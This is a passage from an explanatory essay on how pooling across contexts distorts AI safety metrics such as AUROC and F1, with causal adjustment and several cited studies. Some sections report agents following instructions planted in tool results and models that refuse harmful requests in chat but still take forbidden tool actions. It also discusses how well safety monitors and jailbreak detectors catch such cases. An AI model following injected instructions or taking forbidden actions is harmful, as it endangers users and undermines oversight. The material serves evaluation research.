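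pooled AUROC = b₁g₁P₁₁ + b₂g₂P₂₂ + b₁g₂P₁₂ + b₂g₁P₂₁

The first two terms contain the within-context AUROCs. The last two compare a bad case from one context with a good case from the other, which no within-context AUROC does. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) writes out the same four terms for two groups of patients and calls the cross-group ones xAUC, following Kallus and Zhou (2019). With more contexts, there is one term for every ordered pair of contexts. If ten contexts each supply a tenth of the bad cases and a tenth of the good ones, 90% of the pairs contain cases from different contexts.

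In an invented example, detector A gives every good chat a score of 1, every bad chat a 2, every good agent run a 3 and every bad agent run a 4. Agent runs might score higher because they are full of commands and file names, which look suspicious whatever the model is doing. Detector B has an AUROC of 0.9 in each context, with the same score distributions in both. Half of the bad cases and half of the good ones come from chat.

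| Bad case from | Good case from | Share of pairs | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 25% | 1 (2 against 1) | 0.9 |
| Agent runs | Agent runs | 25% | 1 (4 against 3) | 0.9 |
| Agent runs | Chat | 25% | 1 (4 against 1) | 0.9 |
| Chat | Agent runs | 25% | 0 (2 against 3) | 0.9 |
| All pairs | | 100% | 0.75 | 0.9 |

A is perfect in each context and B is not, but B has the higher pooled AUROC. A misranks only the pairs in the fourth row, so its pooled AUROC is 1 − b₁g₂. If 90% of the bad cases come from chat and 90% of the good ones from agent runs, these pairs are 81% of the total and A's pooled AUROC falls to 0.19, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. If the proportions are reversed, it rises to 0.99. B's pooled AUROC stays at 0.9 throughout.

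A test set can easily be this lopsided if its builders collected attacks from chat logs and ordinary work from agent logs. The swings are smaller in real use if bad cases are about equally common in the two contexts. In that case, if chat makes up a share w of all cases, A's pooled AUROC is 1 − w(1 − w), which never falls below 0.75. B still scores higher unless one context supplies at least 89% of the cases.

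A detector that cannot tell bad cases from good ones within either context can also get a high pooled AUROC. Suppose a detector gives every agent run a 1 and every chat a 0. Its AUROC is 0.5 within each context, because all the pairs there are ties. If 90% of the bad cases are agent runs and 90% of the good ones are chats, its pooled AUROC is 0.9, the same as B's. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) describes an extreme case in research that predicts whether a model's attempt at a problem will succeed. If the model attempts each problem only once, every pair compares two different problems, so a predictor can get a high AUROC just by recognising the hard ones.

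Easy comparisons between contexts inflate AUROC in other fields too. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) uses distance to the nearest geological fault to predict where gold deposits lie. The AUROC is 0.89 over the whole map but 0.66 within 5 km of a fault, where the comparisons are harder. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns of the opposite error, that an overall AUROC of 0.5 can hide real discrimination within subgroups. For example, Detector A's pooled AUROC is 0.5 when about 71% of the bad cases are chats and 71% of the good ones are agent runs, even though it makes no mistakes within either group.

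### How often consistent winners lose

In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) looked for such reversals in real scores. They used 11,019 published answers from the language model Stable LM 2 12B on four tasks: multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), questions about a story (CoQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and trivia (TriviaQA). The published data includes scores from 35 methods of estimating the model's uncertainty about each answer. Here a bad case is a wrong answer, and a good method gives wrong answers higher uncertainty scores than correct ones.

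The 35 methods make 595 pairs. The researchers split the answers into two halves and used the first to find which method in each pair had the higher pooled AUROC when the four tasks had equal weight. In 238 pairs, that method also had the higher AUROC within every task. The researchers then varied the shares of the four tasks, without changing the answers or scores within each task, and searched every possible mixture for one that gave that method the lower pooled AUROC. They found one for 62 of the 238 pairs.

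Most of these results held up on the second half of the answers. With the mixtures fixed in advance, 55 of the 62 leaders lost again, and 40 of those 55 still led within all four tasks. A new search of the second half found 66 reversals among 239 consistent winners.

In one of the pairs, the first method treats an answer as uncertain if the model gave the whole answer a low probability. The other measures how much several answers to the same question contradict each other. On the second half of the data, the first method leads by at least 0.014 in every task and by 0.080 when the tasks are weighted equally, but it trails by 0.079 when half the questions are mathematics and half are trivia. This is probably because long answers have a low probability whether or not they are right, and worked mathematics answers are much longer than trivia answers. Moving between 13% and 17% of the weight away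 from the equal mix was enough to put the first method behind by 0.01.

Differences in score scale seem to cause these reversals. Movahhedrad and colleagues replaced each score with its approximate rank among the scores from the same task, which leaves the order within each task unchanged. This removed all 66 reversals in the second half. The same treatment would raise detector A's pooled AUROC to 1. But if one context really is more dangerous than another, ranking within contexts discards that information.

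The result also depends on how the answers are marked. The published labels for the story questions count an answer as correct only if it matches the stored answer exactly, and a more lenient rule changed 676 of the 2,000 labels. Only 13 of the 62 reversals still appeared on the second half under all three marking rules tested.

Their vision study gave a more reassuring result. They ran one image classifier, ResNet-50, on 1,000 photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur or snow, at three levels of severity. They compared four scores for predicting the classifier's errors, two at a time at each severity, for 18 comparisons in all. With the corruptions grouped into four families, one score did better in every family in 15 of the 18 comparisons, and on separate photographs all 15 winners stayed ahead for every mixture of families. With the 15 corruptions kept separate, one score did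 better on every corruption in 14 comparisons. Ten of those winners stayed ahead for every mixture, one lost by at least 0.05 under some mixture, and the method was inconclusive for the other three. The classifier's error rate ranged from 25% to 93% depending on the corruption, so large differences in difficulty do not by themselves produce reversals.

These results concern wrong quiz answers and misclassified photographs, not safety data, so 62 in 238 can't tell us how often two detectors of unsafe behaviour would swap places. Movahhedrad and colleagues point out that the 595 pairs share the same methods and answers, so even within this field the count is not an estimate of how common reversals are. They searched all mixtures as a stress test, including ones that no real user population would have. They planned a replication with human-checked labels but have not run it. In a smaller test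 on Qwen3-1.7B, one of four consistent winners lost at a mixture chosen in advance, and ranking within tasks reduced that loss but did not remove it.

Every reversal in the language data could be found by mixing only two tasks, but Movahhedrad and colleagues use a detector much like A to prove that this is not true in general. Suppose A has a third context, where good cases score 5 and bad cases score 6, and bad cases are equally common in all three contexts. A's pooled AUROC is then at least 0.75 for any mix of two contexts, but 0.67 for an equal mix of all three. A rival with an AUROC of 0.71 in every context and every mix would lose to A in each context and in every two-way mix, but win on the equal mix of all three.

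Pooling can also change the ranking of methods even on a benchmark's own mix of questions. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, compared ways of predicting whether a model had answered questions about sounds and images correctly. For one of their two models, asking the model how likely it was to be right had a pooled AUROC of 0.698, compared with 0.650 for their own method. Averaged over the benchmark's four parts, the figures were 0.656 and 0.660. This second gap is too small to show that either method is better, so the pooled lead came almost entirely from comparisons between parts. The model was more confident on the parts where it was more accurate, which raises pooled AUROC even if confidence does little to separate right answers from wrong ones within a part.

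### One threshold for every context

There is a good argument for the pooled value. A deployed detector has to turn its score into a decision, and many systems use one threshold for everything, so that any case scoring above it triggers an alarm. Under such a system, detector A's perfect record in each context is of little use:

| Threshold for detector A | Bad cases caught | Good cases flagged |
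|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | All | All agent runs, no chats |
| 2.5 | All in agent runs, none in chat | All agent runs, no chats |
| 3.5 | All in agent runs, none in chat | None |

No single threshold catches every bad case without flagging good ones. Only pairs of cases from different contexts reveal this, so a tester who leaves them out will overrate A.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, found this problem in safety data. He trained probes on five language models to recognise harmful requests, then tested them on 70 pairs, each containing a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic. The harmful request scored higher in 83% to 93% of the pairs, depending on the model. Pooled AUROC, which also compares requests from different pairs, was only 0.70 to 0.86. The thresholds he set on the training task caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the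 legitimate ones. Even when he chose new thresholds using other pairs of the same kind, the average of the two error rates was 23% to 33%, which is worse than an operator would expect from the within-pair figures.

The argument is weaker when the system can detect which context it is in. Software can usually detect whether the model has been given tools, so it can use a threshold of 1.5 in chat and 3.5 in agent runs. Detector A then catches every bad case with no false alarms, and its within-context AUROCs are the relevant ones. This wouldn't work for Schwarz's probes, because nobody can set a separate threshold for every topic in advance. Separate thresholds also need more data. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that it takes at least 59 independent good cases to set a threshold that keeps false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence. At that rate, setting separate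 thresholds for ten contexts would take at least 590 good cases.

Even when an operator uses a single threshold for all cases, pooled AUROC may be the wrong metric, because it averages over every possible threshold. Good cases usually far outnumber bad ones, so the threshold has to be strict. At a threshold of 3.5, detector A catches half of the bad cases with no false alarms. If detector B's scores follow bell curves of equal width, it catches about 30% of the bad cases at a 1% false alarm rate and about 57% at a 5% rate. A is therefore better when the false alarm rate is limited to 1%, even though its pooled AUROC is 0.75 and B's is 0.9. However, the bad cases A catches are all agent runs, so it would miss every bad chat.

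Gao's own results show how large the gap between AUROC and performance at a threshold can be. One of his monitors reads an agent's activations just after the agent receives a tool result containing a planted instruction, and predicts whether the agent will follow it. The monitor's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC compared single attempts, while the limit applied to sets of ten attempts at the same task, any of which could set off a false alarm. Gao also considers 38 cases too few, because he had required 40 in advance. In another of his tests, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught 64% of bad cases at the 5% threshold.

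The false-alarm rate at a given threshold also depends on the context mix. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. With thresholds set to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a curated set of instructions, one detector flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model it was monitoring. When they reset the thresholds on real prompts, some detectors with a high AUROC for a type of jailbreak caught few examples of it. An overall limit on false alarms can also hide differences between contexts. If two contexts have equal numbers of harmless cases, a detector can meet a 5% limit by flagging 10% of them in one context and none in the other.

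### F1 over cases and over the whole set

Once a detector has a threshold, testers often summarise its decisions with the F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are bad, with recall, the share of bad cases that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × bad cases flagged / (all cases flagged + all bad cases)

It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The pooled F1 is a weighted average of the within-context values, but each context's weight is its share of the denominator, and the denominator includes the number of cases flagged. Two detectors that see the same cases can therefore have different weights, and this is enough for a Simpson reversal. In this invented example, each context has 1,000 cases, of which 100 are bad:

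| | Detector G | Detector H |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 flagged, 90 of them bad: F1 0.90 | 100 flagged, 88 of them bad: F1 0.88 |
| Agent runs | 900 flagged, 100 of them bad: F1 0.20 | 20 flagged, 10 of them bad: F1 0.17 |
| All cases | 1,000 flagged, 190 of them bad: F1 0.32 | 120 flagged, 98 of them bad: F1 0.61 |

G has the higher F1 in each context, but it flags so many agent runs that they get 83% of the weight in its pooled score, compared with 38% in H's. Even the within-context scores don't show which detector is better, because that depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. G misses 10 bad cases and raises 810 false alarms, while H misses 102 and raises 22.

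Computing F1 separately for each example and averaging the results creates a related problem. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies it because developers often train language models on scores for individual examples, then evaluate them with a score for the whole data set. The average of the individual scores equals the whole-set score for accuracy, because every example adds 1 to the denominator, but generally not for F1 or for BLEU, a measure of translation quality.

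For a single case, F1 is 1 if the case is bad and the detector flags it, and 0 if the detector makes either kind of mistake. If the case is good and the detector does not flag it, F1 is zero divided by zero. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the top and bottom of the fraction, which turns this result into 1. Every correct decision then scores 1 and every mistake scores almost 0, so the average over cases is almost equal to accuracy. Yuan and colleagues prove that a larger constant does not help, because the average still depends only on the number of mistakes. If 1% of cases are bad, a detector that never flags anything has an average F1 of about 0.99 by this method, even though its F1 over the whole set is 0.

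Yuan and colleagues also compared per-example and whole-set scores during training. On two data sets of paraphrased sentences, the two scores did not move in the same direction in 59 of 115 steps and 46 of 100 steps. For translation, measured by BLEU, this happened in 77 of 195 steps. Models trained on an F1-like score for individual examples ended with a slightly lower whole-set F1 than models trained in the standard way (89.0 against 89.8 on one paraphrase set and 87.4 against 87.8 on the other). These are ordinary language tasks rather than safety tests, but a developer who trains a detector of unsafe behaviour on per-example F1 would face the same mismatch.

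## The causal account of when to pool and when to separate

When a split reverses a ranking, the right decision can differ for the same counts, depending on how the cases came to be in their groups. Lindley and Novick (1979, published 1981) showed this in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* by interpreting one table in two ways. In the first, the columns are a medical treatment and a control, and the counts are patients who recovered. In the second, the columns are a white and a black variety of a plant, and the counts are plants with a high yield.

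| | Treatment, or white variety | Control, or black variety |
|---|---|---|
| Men, or tall plants | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women, or short plants | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The doctor should prefer the control. Men recover more often than women with or without the treatment, and three quarters of the treated patients were men, so the treatment looks better than it is. If the treated and untreated groups each had equal numbers of men and women, 40% of treated patients would recover, compared with 50% of untreated patients. Someone who trusted the bottom row would withhold the treatment from any patient whose sex was known, but give it to a patient whose sex was unknown. Pearl quotes Novick, who called that conclusion ridiculous.

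The farmer should plant the white variety. It tends to grow tall, and tall plants yield more, so its height is part of the benefit. Comparing only plants of the same height would leave out that benefit. Lindley and Novick conclude that there can be no single correct way to analyse such a table.

A larger sample would not show whether to pool or separate the data. Pearl notes that a process in which sex influences the treatment can generate the same tables as one in which a plant's variety influences its height. No statistical test can therefore distinguish the two processes, and the analyst needs to know something about where the data came from. *The Simpson's paradox unraveled* (Hernán, Clayton and Keiding, 2011) makes the same point about Simpson's own example, in which the paradox disappears once knowledge of the subject guides the analysis.

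### Causal diagrams and back-door paths

A causal diagram joins factors with arrows that run from causes to effects. A simple diagram for a log of real use has three arrows:

- context → model, because users or routing software consider the context when they choose a model
- context → unsafe result, because some contexts are harder than others
- model → unsafe result, which is the effect that the tester wants to measure

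The model and the unsafe result are connected in two ways here. One is the direct arrow from the model to the result. The other is the path model ← context → unsafe result, which Pearl calls a back-door path because it begins with an arrow into the model. This path makes models that handle harder cases look less safe than others, even if all of them are equally safe. The context is a confounder in this diagram. Comparing the models within one context blocks the path, since a context that stays the same cannot explain a difference in results.

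Pearl's *back-door criterion* sets two conditions for splitting results by a factor. The model must not influence the factor, directly or indirectly, and holding the factor fixed must block every back-door path. In the medical story, where treatment takes the place of the model, a patient's sex meets both conditions. Plant height fails the first condition because the variety influences it, and so does conversation length if a model prolongs its own conversations.

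### The unsafe rate if every case went to one model

The invented models A and B from the arithmetic section illustrate the adjustment. A is unsafe in 1% of short conversations and 10% of long ones, and B is unsafe in 2% and 12%. Each model has 1,000 conversations, and 60% of A's are long, compared with 10% of B's. Suppose that a router, a program that picks a model for each request, sent the long jobs mainly to A, and that the job alone determines a conversation's length.

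A's pooled score of 6.4% is the unsafe rate among the conversations A received, or P(unsafe | A). A company considering moving all its traffic to A needs the unsafe rate if every conversation went to A. Pearl writes this as P(unsafe | do(A)), where "do" means that someone sets the model rather than observing which one was used. The company can calculate this rate from the log in three steps.

1. Split the unknown rate by context, like any pooled rate. It equals P(short | do(A)) × P(unsafe | do(A), short) plus the same product for long conversations.
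2. Replace the shares. Sending every job to A does not change how many jobs are long, so P(long | do(A)) is the share of long conversations in the whole log. That is 700 of 2,000, or 35%.
3. Replace the rates. If length blocks every back-door path, the long conversations that went to A are comparable with the long conversations that went to B. A's rate on all of them would therefore be the 10% that it had on its own.

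The result is the *back-door adjustment formula*:

P(unsafe | do(A)) = sum over contexts of P(context) × P(unsafe | A, context)

For A this gives 0.65 × 1% + 0.35 × 10% = 4.15%, and for B 0.65 × 2% + 0.35 × 12% = 5.5%. On these 2,000 conversations, A would produce about 83 unsafe results and B about 110. The only difference from the pooled score is that each group is weighted by its share of all cases instead of its share of one model's cases. This is a standardised score, and the reason for using it comes from the diagram.

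Pearl cites a "sure-thing" theorem that rules out a reversal when an action does not change the relative sizes of the groups. If such an action makes an event more likely in every group, it also makes the event more likely overall. He thinks people find Simpson's paradox surprising because they know this intuitively and read the pooled comparison as the effect of an action.

### Choosing what to split by

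A router's choices are easier to adjust for than a person's because its rule is written down. If the router uses only features that the log records, splitting by those features blocks every back-door path, even if other things also make a case hard. But people may choose a model for reasons the log doesn't record. For example, a security researcher might take the riskiest requests to one model, and those requests could look ordinary in a log that records only length. Pearl notes that in such cases neither the pooled nor the separate rates need be correct, and the analyst has to measure something more.

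The formula also requires a rate for each model in each context. If the router had sent every long conversation to A, nobody would know how B behaves in them. B's 2% rate in short conversations would contribute 1.3 points to its overall rate, and long conversations could add anything from 0 to 35 points. B's overall rate could then be anywhere between 1.3% and 36.3%, so we could not tell whether B is safer than A, whose rate is 4.15%. The same gap appears when a benchmark has no valid results for a model on one subset, as with Gemini's missing sycophancy scores in Gringras's study. A tester can then compare the models only on the contexts they share.

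Splitting by more factors can make a comparison worse. In an invented example, strict companies use model J and lenient companies use model K. Each model has 1,000 users, 200 of them malicious, and each user has one conversation. J is unsafe in 25% of conversations with malicious users and K in 20%, while both are unsafe in 1% of conversations with ordinary users, so K is safer. Before any of these conversations, the strict companies had flagged all 200 of their malicious users and 200 ordinary ones. The lenient companies had flagged 100 malicious users and no ordinary ones.

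| | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged accounts | 52 of 400 (13%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Other accounts | 6 of 600 (1%) | 28 of 900 (3.1%) |
| All accounts | 58 of 1,000 (5.8%) | 48 of 1,000 (4.8%) |

This is a Simpson reversal in which the pooled ranking is correct. The two models have the same share of malicious users overall, but different shares within each group. Half of J's flagged users are malicious, compared with all of K's. Among unflagged users, none of J's are malicious, compared with one in nine of K's.

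Pearl calls a factor like the flag a *collider* because two arrows meet at it, here from the company's policy and from the user's intentions. A collider blocks a path until someone holds it fixed. In his example of two independent coin tosses, once we know that at least one coin landed tails, seeing heads on one proves that the other is tails.

The flags were older than the conversations, so checking that a factor came before the model's reply is not enough. Pearl also draws a diagram with five factors in which the correct answer alternates between the pooled and the separate data as an analyst adds the factors one at a time. Dai and Wang prove that a ranking can reverse at every new split of the data, but their proof does not show which ranking to believe. An analyst can work that out from a diagram like Pearl's if the diagram is correct.

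### Identical cases and random assignment

Running every model on the same cases removes the arrow from context to model, because the case no longer influences which model gets it. This holds even for contexts that nobody recorded, so the pooled score equals the adjusted one, and the tester does not need a causal diagram to justify pooling.

Random assignment achieves the same thing on average. Christensen (2014), in *Comment*, part of the same journal discussion as Pearl's article, notes that randomisation would produce the imbalance in the medical table only by extreme bad luck. If 40 of the 80 patients had been picked at random for treatment, the probability of picking 30 or more men would be about 1 in 130,000. Smaller imbalances are common in small samples, so a tester who expects a factor to matter can randomise separately within each of its levels.

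Neither method corrects for a test whose cases differ from the intended use.

### Usage logs with confounded model choice

Random assignment is harder with real users, because some of them get a model they would not have chosen. Companies therefore tend to have large logs and small experiments. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study how to combine the two to estimate the average score each model would get if everyone used it. Their method draws on three sources of data:

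- The usage log is large, but users chose their own models. A reader who likes concise prose may pick a terse model and also rate its summaries highly, so the ratings partly reflect who chose the model.
- The randomised experiment is small, but chance picks the model. Users' hidden preferences therefore do not differ systematically between models.
- The simulator reruns any model on stored requests. It shows what each model would have written, but not how users would have scored it.

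Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the simulator are enough. The analyst first uses the experiment to learn a scoring rule r(x, m), the average score that output m receives in context x. The simulator then generates the outputs that a given model would produce in that context, and the rule scores them:

value of the model in context x = average of r(x, m) over the model's outputs m

Averaging this value over all contexts gives the model's overall value. The comparison is valid without the log. Under their assumptions, a log of any size can only make the estimates more precise and cannot replace the experiment.

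The proof assumes that the simulator behaves like the deployed model and that its outputs fall within the range the experiment covered. A given kind of user must have the same chance of giving each score to the same output in the same context, whether in the log, the experiment or later use. The experiment's contexts must also match the population of interest, and a user's hidden traits may affect the output only through the recorded context. This last assumption limits the result to single exchanges, because in a long conversation the user's aims shape each new message and therefore the replies. The method does not yet cover the long conversations in which other researchers found some of the largest changes in safety.

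Many safety evaluations are easier to handle. If one fixed judge marks every output using only the recorded request and reply, the user's hidden traits cannot affect the mark. For single exchanges, a tester can then compare models without an experiment by replaying the logged requests through every model and judging the new outputs. An experiment is still necessary if the outcome depends on the user, such as whether someone acted on dangerous advice.

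Jin and Syrgkanis compared six estimation methods in three settings. In one partly artificial setting, where they knew the true values, they varied the strength of the confounding and the sizes of the log and the experiment. Using the log could help when the experiment was small. When the experiment was larger, a method that ignored the log became competitive. No method was best throughout.

The other two settings used stored outputs from real tasks. One had 20 models' summaries of 48 news articles, and the other had coding agents' patches for software bugs. Each method recommended a model for each case, and the researchers measured the regret, which is how far the recommended model's score fell below the best available score. The table gives the regret for the summaries under one of the two scoring schemes.

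| Logged cases | Randomised cases | Experiment only | Best method using the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The log seems to help with 20 randomised cases but not with 200, though the differences are small. The experiment-only method does not use the log, yet its regret with 20 randomised cases is 0.0170 in one row and 0.0140 in another. That gap is probably noise, and it is larger than three of the four differences between the columns.

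A method that used only the confounded log did almost as well as the best one. It had a regret of 0.0128 with the smaller log and 0.0123 with the larger one, and the second-best average rank across all 48 summary settings. The confounding in this test therefore did little harm to the recommendations, so the test is a poor guide to how much harm confounding could do elsewhere. Jin and Syrgkanis also built both the log and the experiment by resampling the same stored outputs. They say these tests do not check the theorem directly, and that a live randomised trial should confirm any deployment decision.

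### Run length and failure in coding agents

Holding a different factor fixed can reverse the well-known finding that coding agents take more steps when they fail. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) checked this earlier finding in 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 software bugs, counting a run as failed if the agent did not fix the bug.

They first compared each agent's failures with its own successes across all tasks. Failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by 14.0% to 111.9%. But every agent takes more steps on harder tasks, and harder tasks produce more failures. Difficulty therefore opens a back-door path between length and failure.

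They then held the task fixed. For each of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, they compared the average lengths of successful and failed runs. Successful runs were longer on 263 tasks (63%), with an average of 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed runs.

Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that difficulty confounds the usual finding, but they acknowledge that their second analysis has a confounder too. On any one task, the successful and failed runs come from different agents, and the more capable agents may have longer runs. Comparing repeated runs by the same agent on the same task would control for both difficulty and agent, but the data contain only one run for each pair. The reversal is good evidence that run length has no fixed relationship to success, but it does not show that an agent would succeed more often if it took more steps.

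Length can still help predict failure. The published effect sizes for the 19 agents convert to AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.78 when length alone is used to distinguish an agent's failed runs from its successful ones. Someone who monitors one agent and does not know how hard its tasks are could use length as a modest warning sign. Mehtiyev and Assunção advise against relying on length alone, which seems right for a signal this weak. Stopping long runs early is an intervention, and neither analysis estimates its effect.

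### Disagreements about the causal account

The statistician David Hand thinks the pooled and separate answers can both be right, because they answer different questions. The routing example supports him. If the router keeps sending long jobs to A, 6.4% of A's conversations will be unsafe, and a manager staffing a team to review them should plan for that number. The adjusted 4.15% is the right figure for a company that wants to send everything to A. Pearl also allows that a treatment can be evidence of recovery without being a cause of it. He says that someone who meets a treated patient of unknown sex should expect a better than usual chance of recovery, because the patient is probably a man.

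Others want to avoid relying on causes as far as possible. Lindley and Novick avoided the word "cause" because they thought nobody had defined it well enough. They asked instead whether a new case is *exchangeable* with the cases in the data, which means roughly that swapping them would not change any expectations. Pearl replies that causal reasoning still guided their judgements, and that Lindley later regretted the choice.

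Christensen's rule is to predict from whatever is known when the choice is made. A doctor knows the patient's sex and should use the separate rates, whereas a farmer buying seed cannot know how tall the plants will grow and should use the pooled ones. In both cases the rule gives the same answer as Pearl's criterion, without a diagram. But it would mislead a buyer choosing between models J and K for a flagged account. The buyer knows the account is flagged, so the rule favors J, which has the lower unsafe rate among flagged accounts, even though K is safer with malicious users and no worse with the rest.

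Christensen would probably not trust that log, because he thinks it is unsafe to infer causes without a randomised experiment. He and Pearl therefore disagree in practice about whether a good causal diagram can make up for the lack of such an experiment. Medical researchers often can't run one, but AI testers can usually rerun the models on the same cases, and when they do, they don't need to settle the disagreement.

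Researchers also disagree about whether the paradox is causal at all. In *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008) describe it statistically, as an association that reverses, shrinks or grows when an analyst controls for another variable. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox*, responds that such changes are common and unsurprising, and that the hard part is choosing which estimate to use, which requires causal knowledge. Pearl calls the arithmetic "Simpson's reversal" and keeps "paradox" for the surprise it causes. Some philosophers find it ad hoc to reserve the name for causal cases.

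The arithmetic of a reversal holds without any causal assumptions. Democrats supported the Civil Rights Act at a higher rate than Republicans in each region but at a lower rate overall, and both statements accurately describe the vote. Two detectors that score the same cases can also reverse their ranking when AUROC is pooled, with no confounder involved. A causal diagram would not settle which detector to use, because that depends on whether the operator can set a separate threshold for each context.

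## Contexts that the model's own behaviour creates

Splitting results by context can mislead when a model's behaviour affects which context a case falls in. If a model ends most hostile conversations at the first message, the few that grow long may be with its most skilful attackers. Its unsafe rate in long conversations can then look bad because it ended the other attackers' conversations early. The back-door criterion rules out this kind of split because it doesn't allow splitting by anything the model influences.

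An *assigned context* is fixed before the model produces any output, while a *realised context* depends partly on what the model does during the run.

| Assigned | Realised |
|---|---|
| Tools that the model may use | Whether the model calls one |
| Planned number of turns | Number of turns the conversation reaches |
| Limit on time or steps | Time or steps the model takes |
| Harmful request in the first message | Whether the model refuses it |

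The same label is often used both for contexts set in advance and for contexts that depend on the model's behaviour. A "tool use" score may cover every run in which the model had tools, or only the runs in which it called one. "Long conversations" may be ones that a tester planned to be long, as Zhu and colleagues did, or ones that a company found by sorting its usage log by length.

Splitting results by a context can mislead even when the context was fixed in advance, as with the flagged accounts in the example of models J and K.

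### Hostile users and long conversations

In this invented example, two new models, A and B, each talk once with each of the same 900 benign and 100 hostile users. All the benign conversations are short and safe. A immediately ends 80 of the hostile conversations. The other 20 grow long, and 10 of them turn unsafe. B immediately ends only 20, and 24 of the remaining 80 turn unsafe.

| | Model A | Model B |
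|---|---|---|
| Short conversations | 0 unsafe of 980 (0%) | 0 unsafe of 920 (0%) |
| Long conversations | 10 unsafe of 20 (50%) | 24 unsafe of 80 (30%) |
| All conversations | 10 unsafe of 1,000 (1.0%) | 24 unsafe of 1,000 (2.4%) |

Model A fails in 50% of its long conversations and model B in 30%, but only 2% of A's conversations become long, compared with 8% of B's. With the same users, the pooled score is therefore 2% × 50% = 1.0% unsafe conversations for A and 8% × 30% = 2.4% for B. The pooled score is the right one for choosing between them, because comparing only the long conversations ignores how much less often A reaches them.

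This is not quite a Simpson reversal, because the models tie in short conversations. If A had one unsafe short conversation, B would be safer at both lengths, but A would still be safer overall, with 1.1% of its conversations unsafe compared with 2.4% of B's.

Standardising by length makes the error worse. Long conversations are 5% of the two logs combined, so the standardised scores are 5% × 50% = 2.5% for A and 5% × 30% = 1.5% for B, and B appears safer. Neither score describes a model that anyone could deploy. A's 2.5% would be the failure rate of a model that fails as often as A in long conversations but gets into them two and a half times as often.

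A's long conversations may go so badly because of which users remain in them. Suppose that 20 of the 100 hostile users are good at disguising what they want, and that neither model stops any of them early.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 skilled hostile users | 10 unsafe | 10 unsafe |
| 80 other hostile users | 0 unsafe | 14 unsafe |
| 900 benign users | 0 unsafe | 0 unsafe |

These counts add up to the same totals as before. A is now as safe as B with skilled users and safer with the other hostile ones. B's rate in long conversations is lower only because it let 60 easier users continue, which diluted the hard cases. Splitting by skill is valid because the users' skill was set before either model replied.

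The same log is also consistent with another explanation. A may end hostile conversations regardless of the user's skill and be worse than B at handling the ones that continue. A would still be the safer model as it stands, but an operator who switched off its ability to end conversations could expect about 50 unsafe results from the 100 hostile users. B would produce about 30 without early endings, if it also ends conversations regardless of skill. If the skilled-user account is right, the two models might do equally badly without early endings. A tester can check which explanation is right by using scripted users who continue for a fixed number of turns whatever the model replies.

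Early endings can also change the number of conversations. If the 80 users whom A turned away each tried again and failed, A would have 1,080 conversations, and its unsafe rate would fall from 1% to 0.93% only because those users were counted twice. Measuring the share of users who obtained something unsafe avoids this, since it is 10 of 1,000 in both cases.

### Runs in which the model calls a tool

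Gupta and colleagues' tool-use data have the same structure as the hostile-user example. In one follow-up experiment, the researchers gave each model 200 harmful requests with tools available and recorded whether it called any tool. Only a forbidden call counts as unsafe, so every run without a call is safe by definition, as every short conversation was in the example. The table gives the results before the researchers intervened in the models' internal workings. Gemma's figure in the middle column can be calculated from its other two figures.

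| Model | Calls a tool | Unsafe, among runs with a call | Unsafe, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R 7B | 13.5% | 89% | 12.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 74% | 13.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5% | 77% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.0% | 61% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.0% | 78% | 46.0% |

Command R is the worst model among runs with a call but the best over all runs. Llama drops from first to fourth, and six of the ten pairs of models switch order. Command R's rate among runs with a call is much less certain than its overall rate because it comes from only 27 runs. Among runs with a call, it trails Qwen by 11 points, or about 1.5 standard errors, whereas over all runs it leads by 34 points, or about eight standard errors. Elsewhere in the paper, Gupta and colleagues report that Command R had a call rate of 11% and that all of those calls were unsafe, which leads to the same conclusion.

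Their main measure also depends on a realised context. It is the percentage of the harmful requests a model refused in chat that still led to a forbidden action, so the model's own refusals determine which requests are counted. They argue that a model's refusal rate in chat cannot affect this number, because requests it did not refuse are excluded. But Qwen refused 75% of the harmful requests and Mistral 44%, so the comparison between them (52% against 29%) covers different requests, and Mistral may have refused only the most blatant ones. The measure still serves its original purpose of showing that a given model's refusals in chat often fail to carry over to its actions, but it is weaker as a way to rank the models.

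### Low tool use as safety or inactivity

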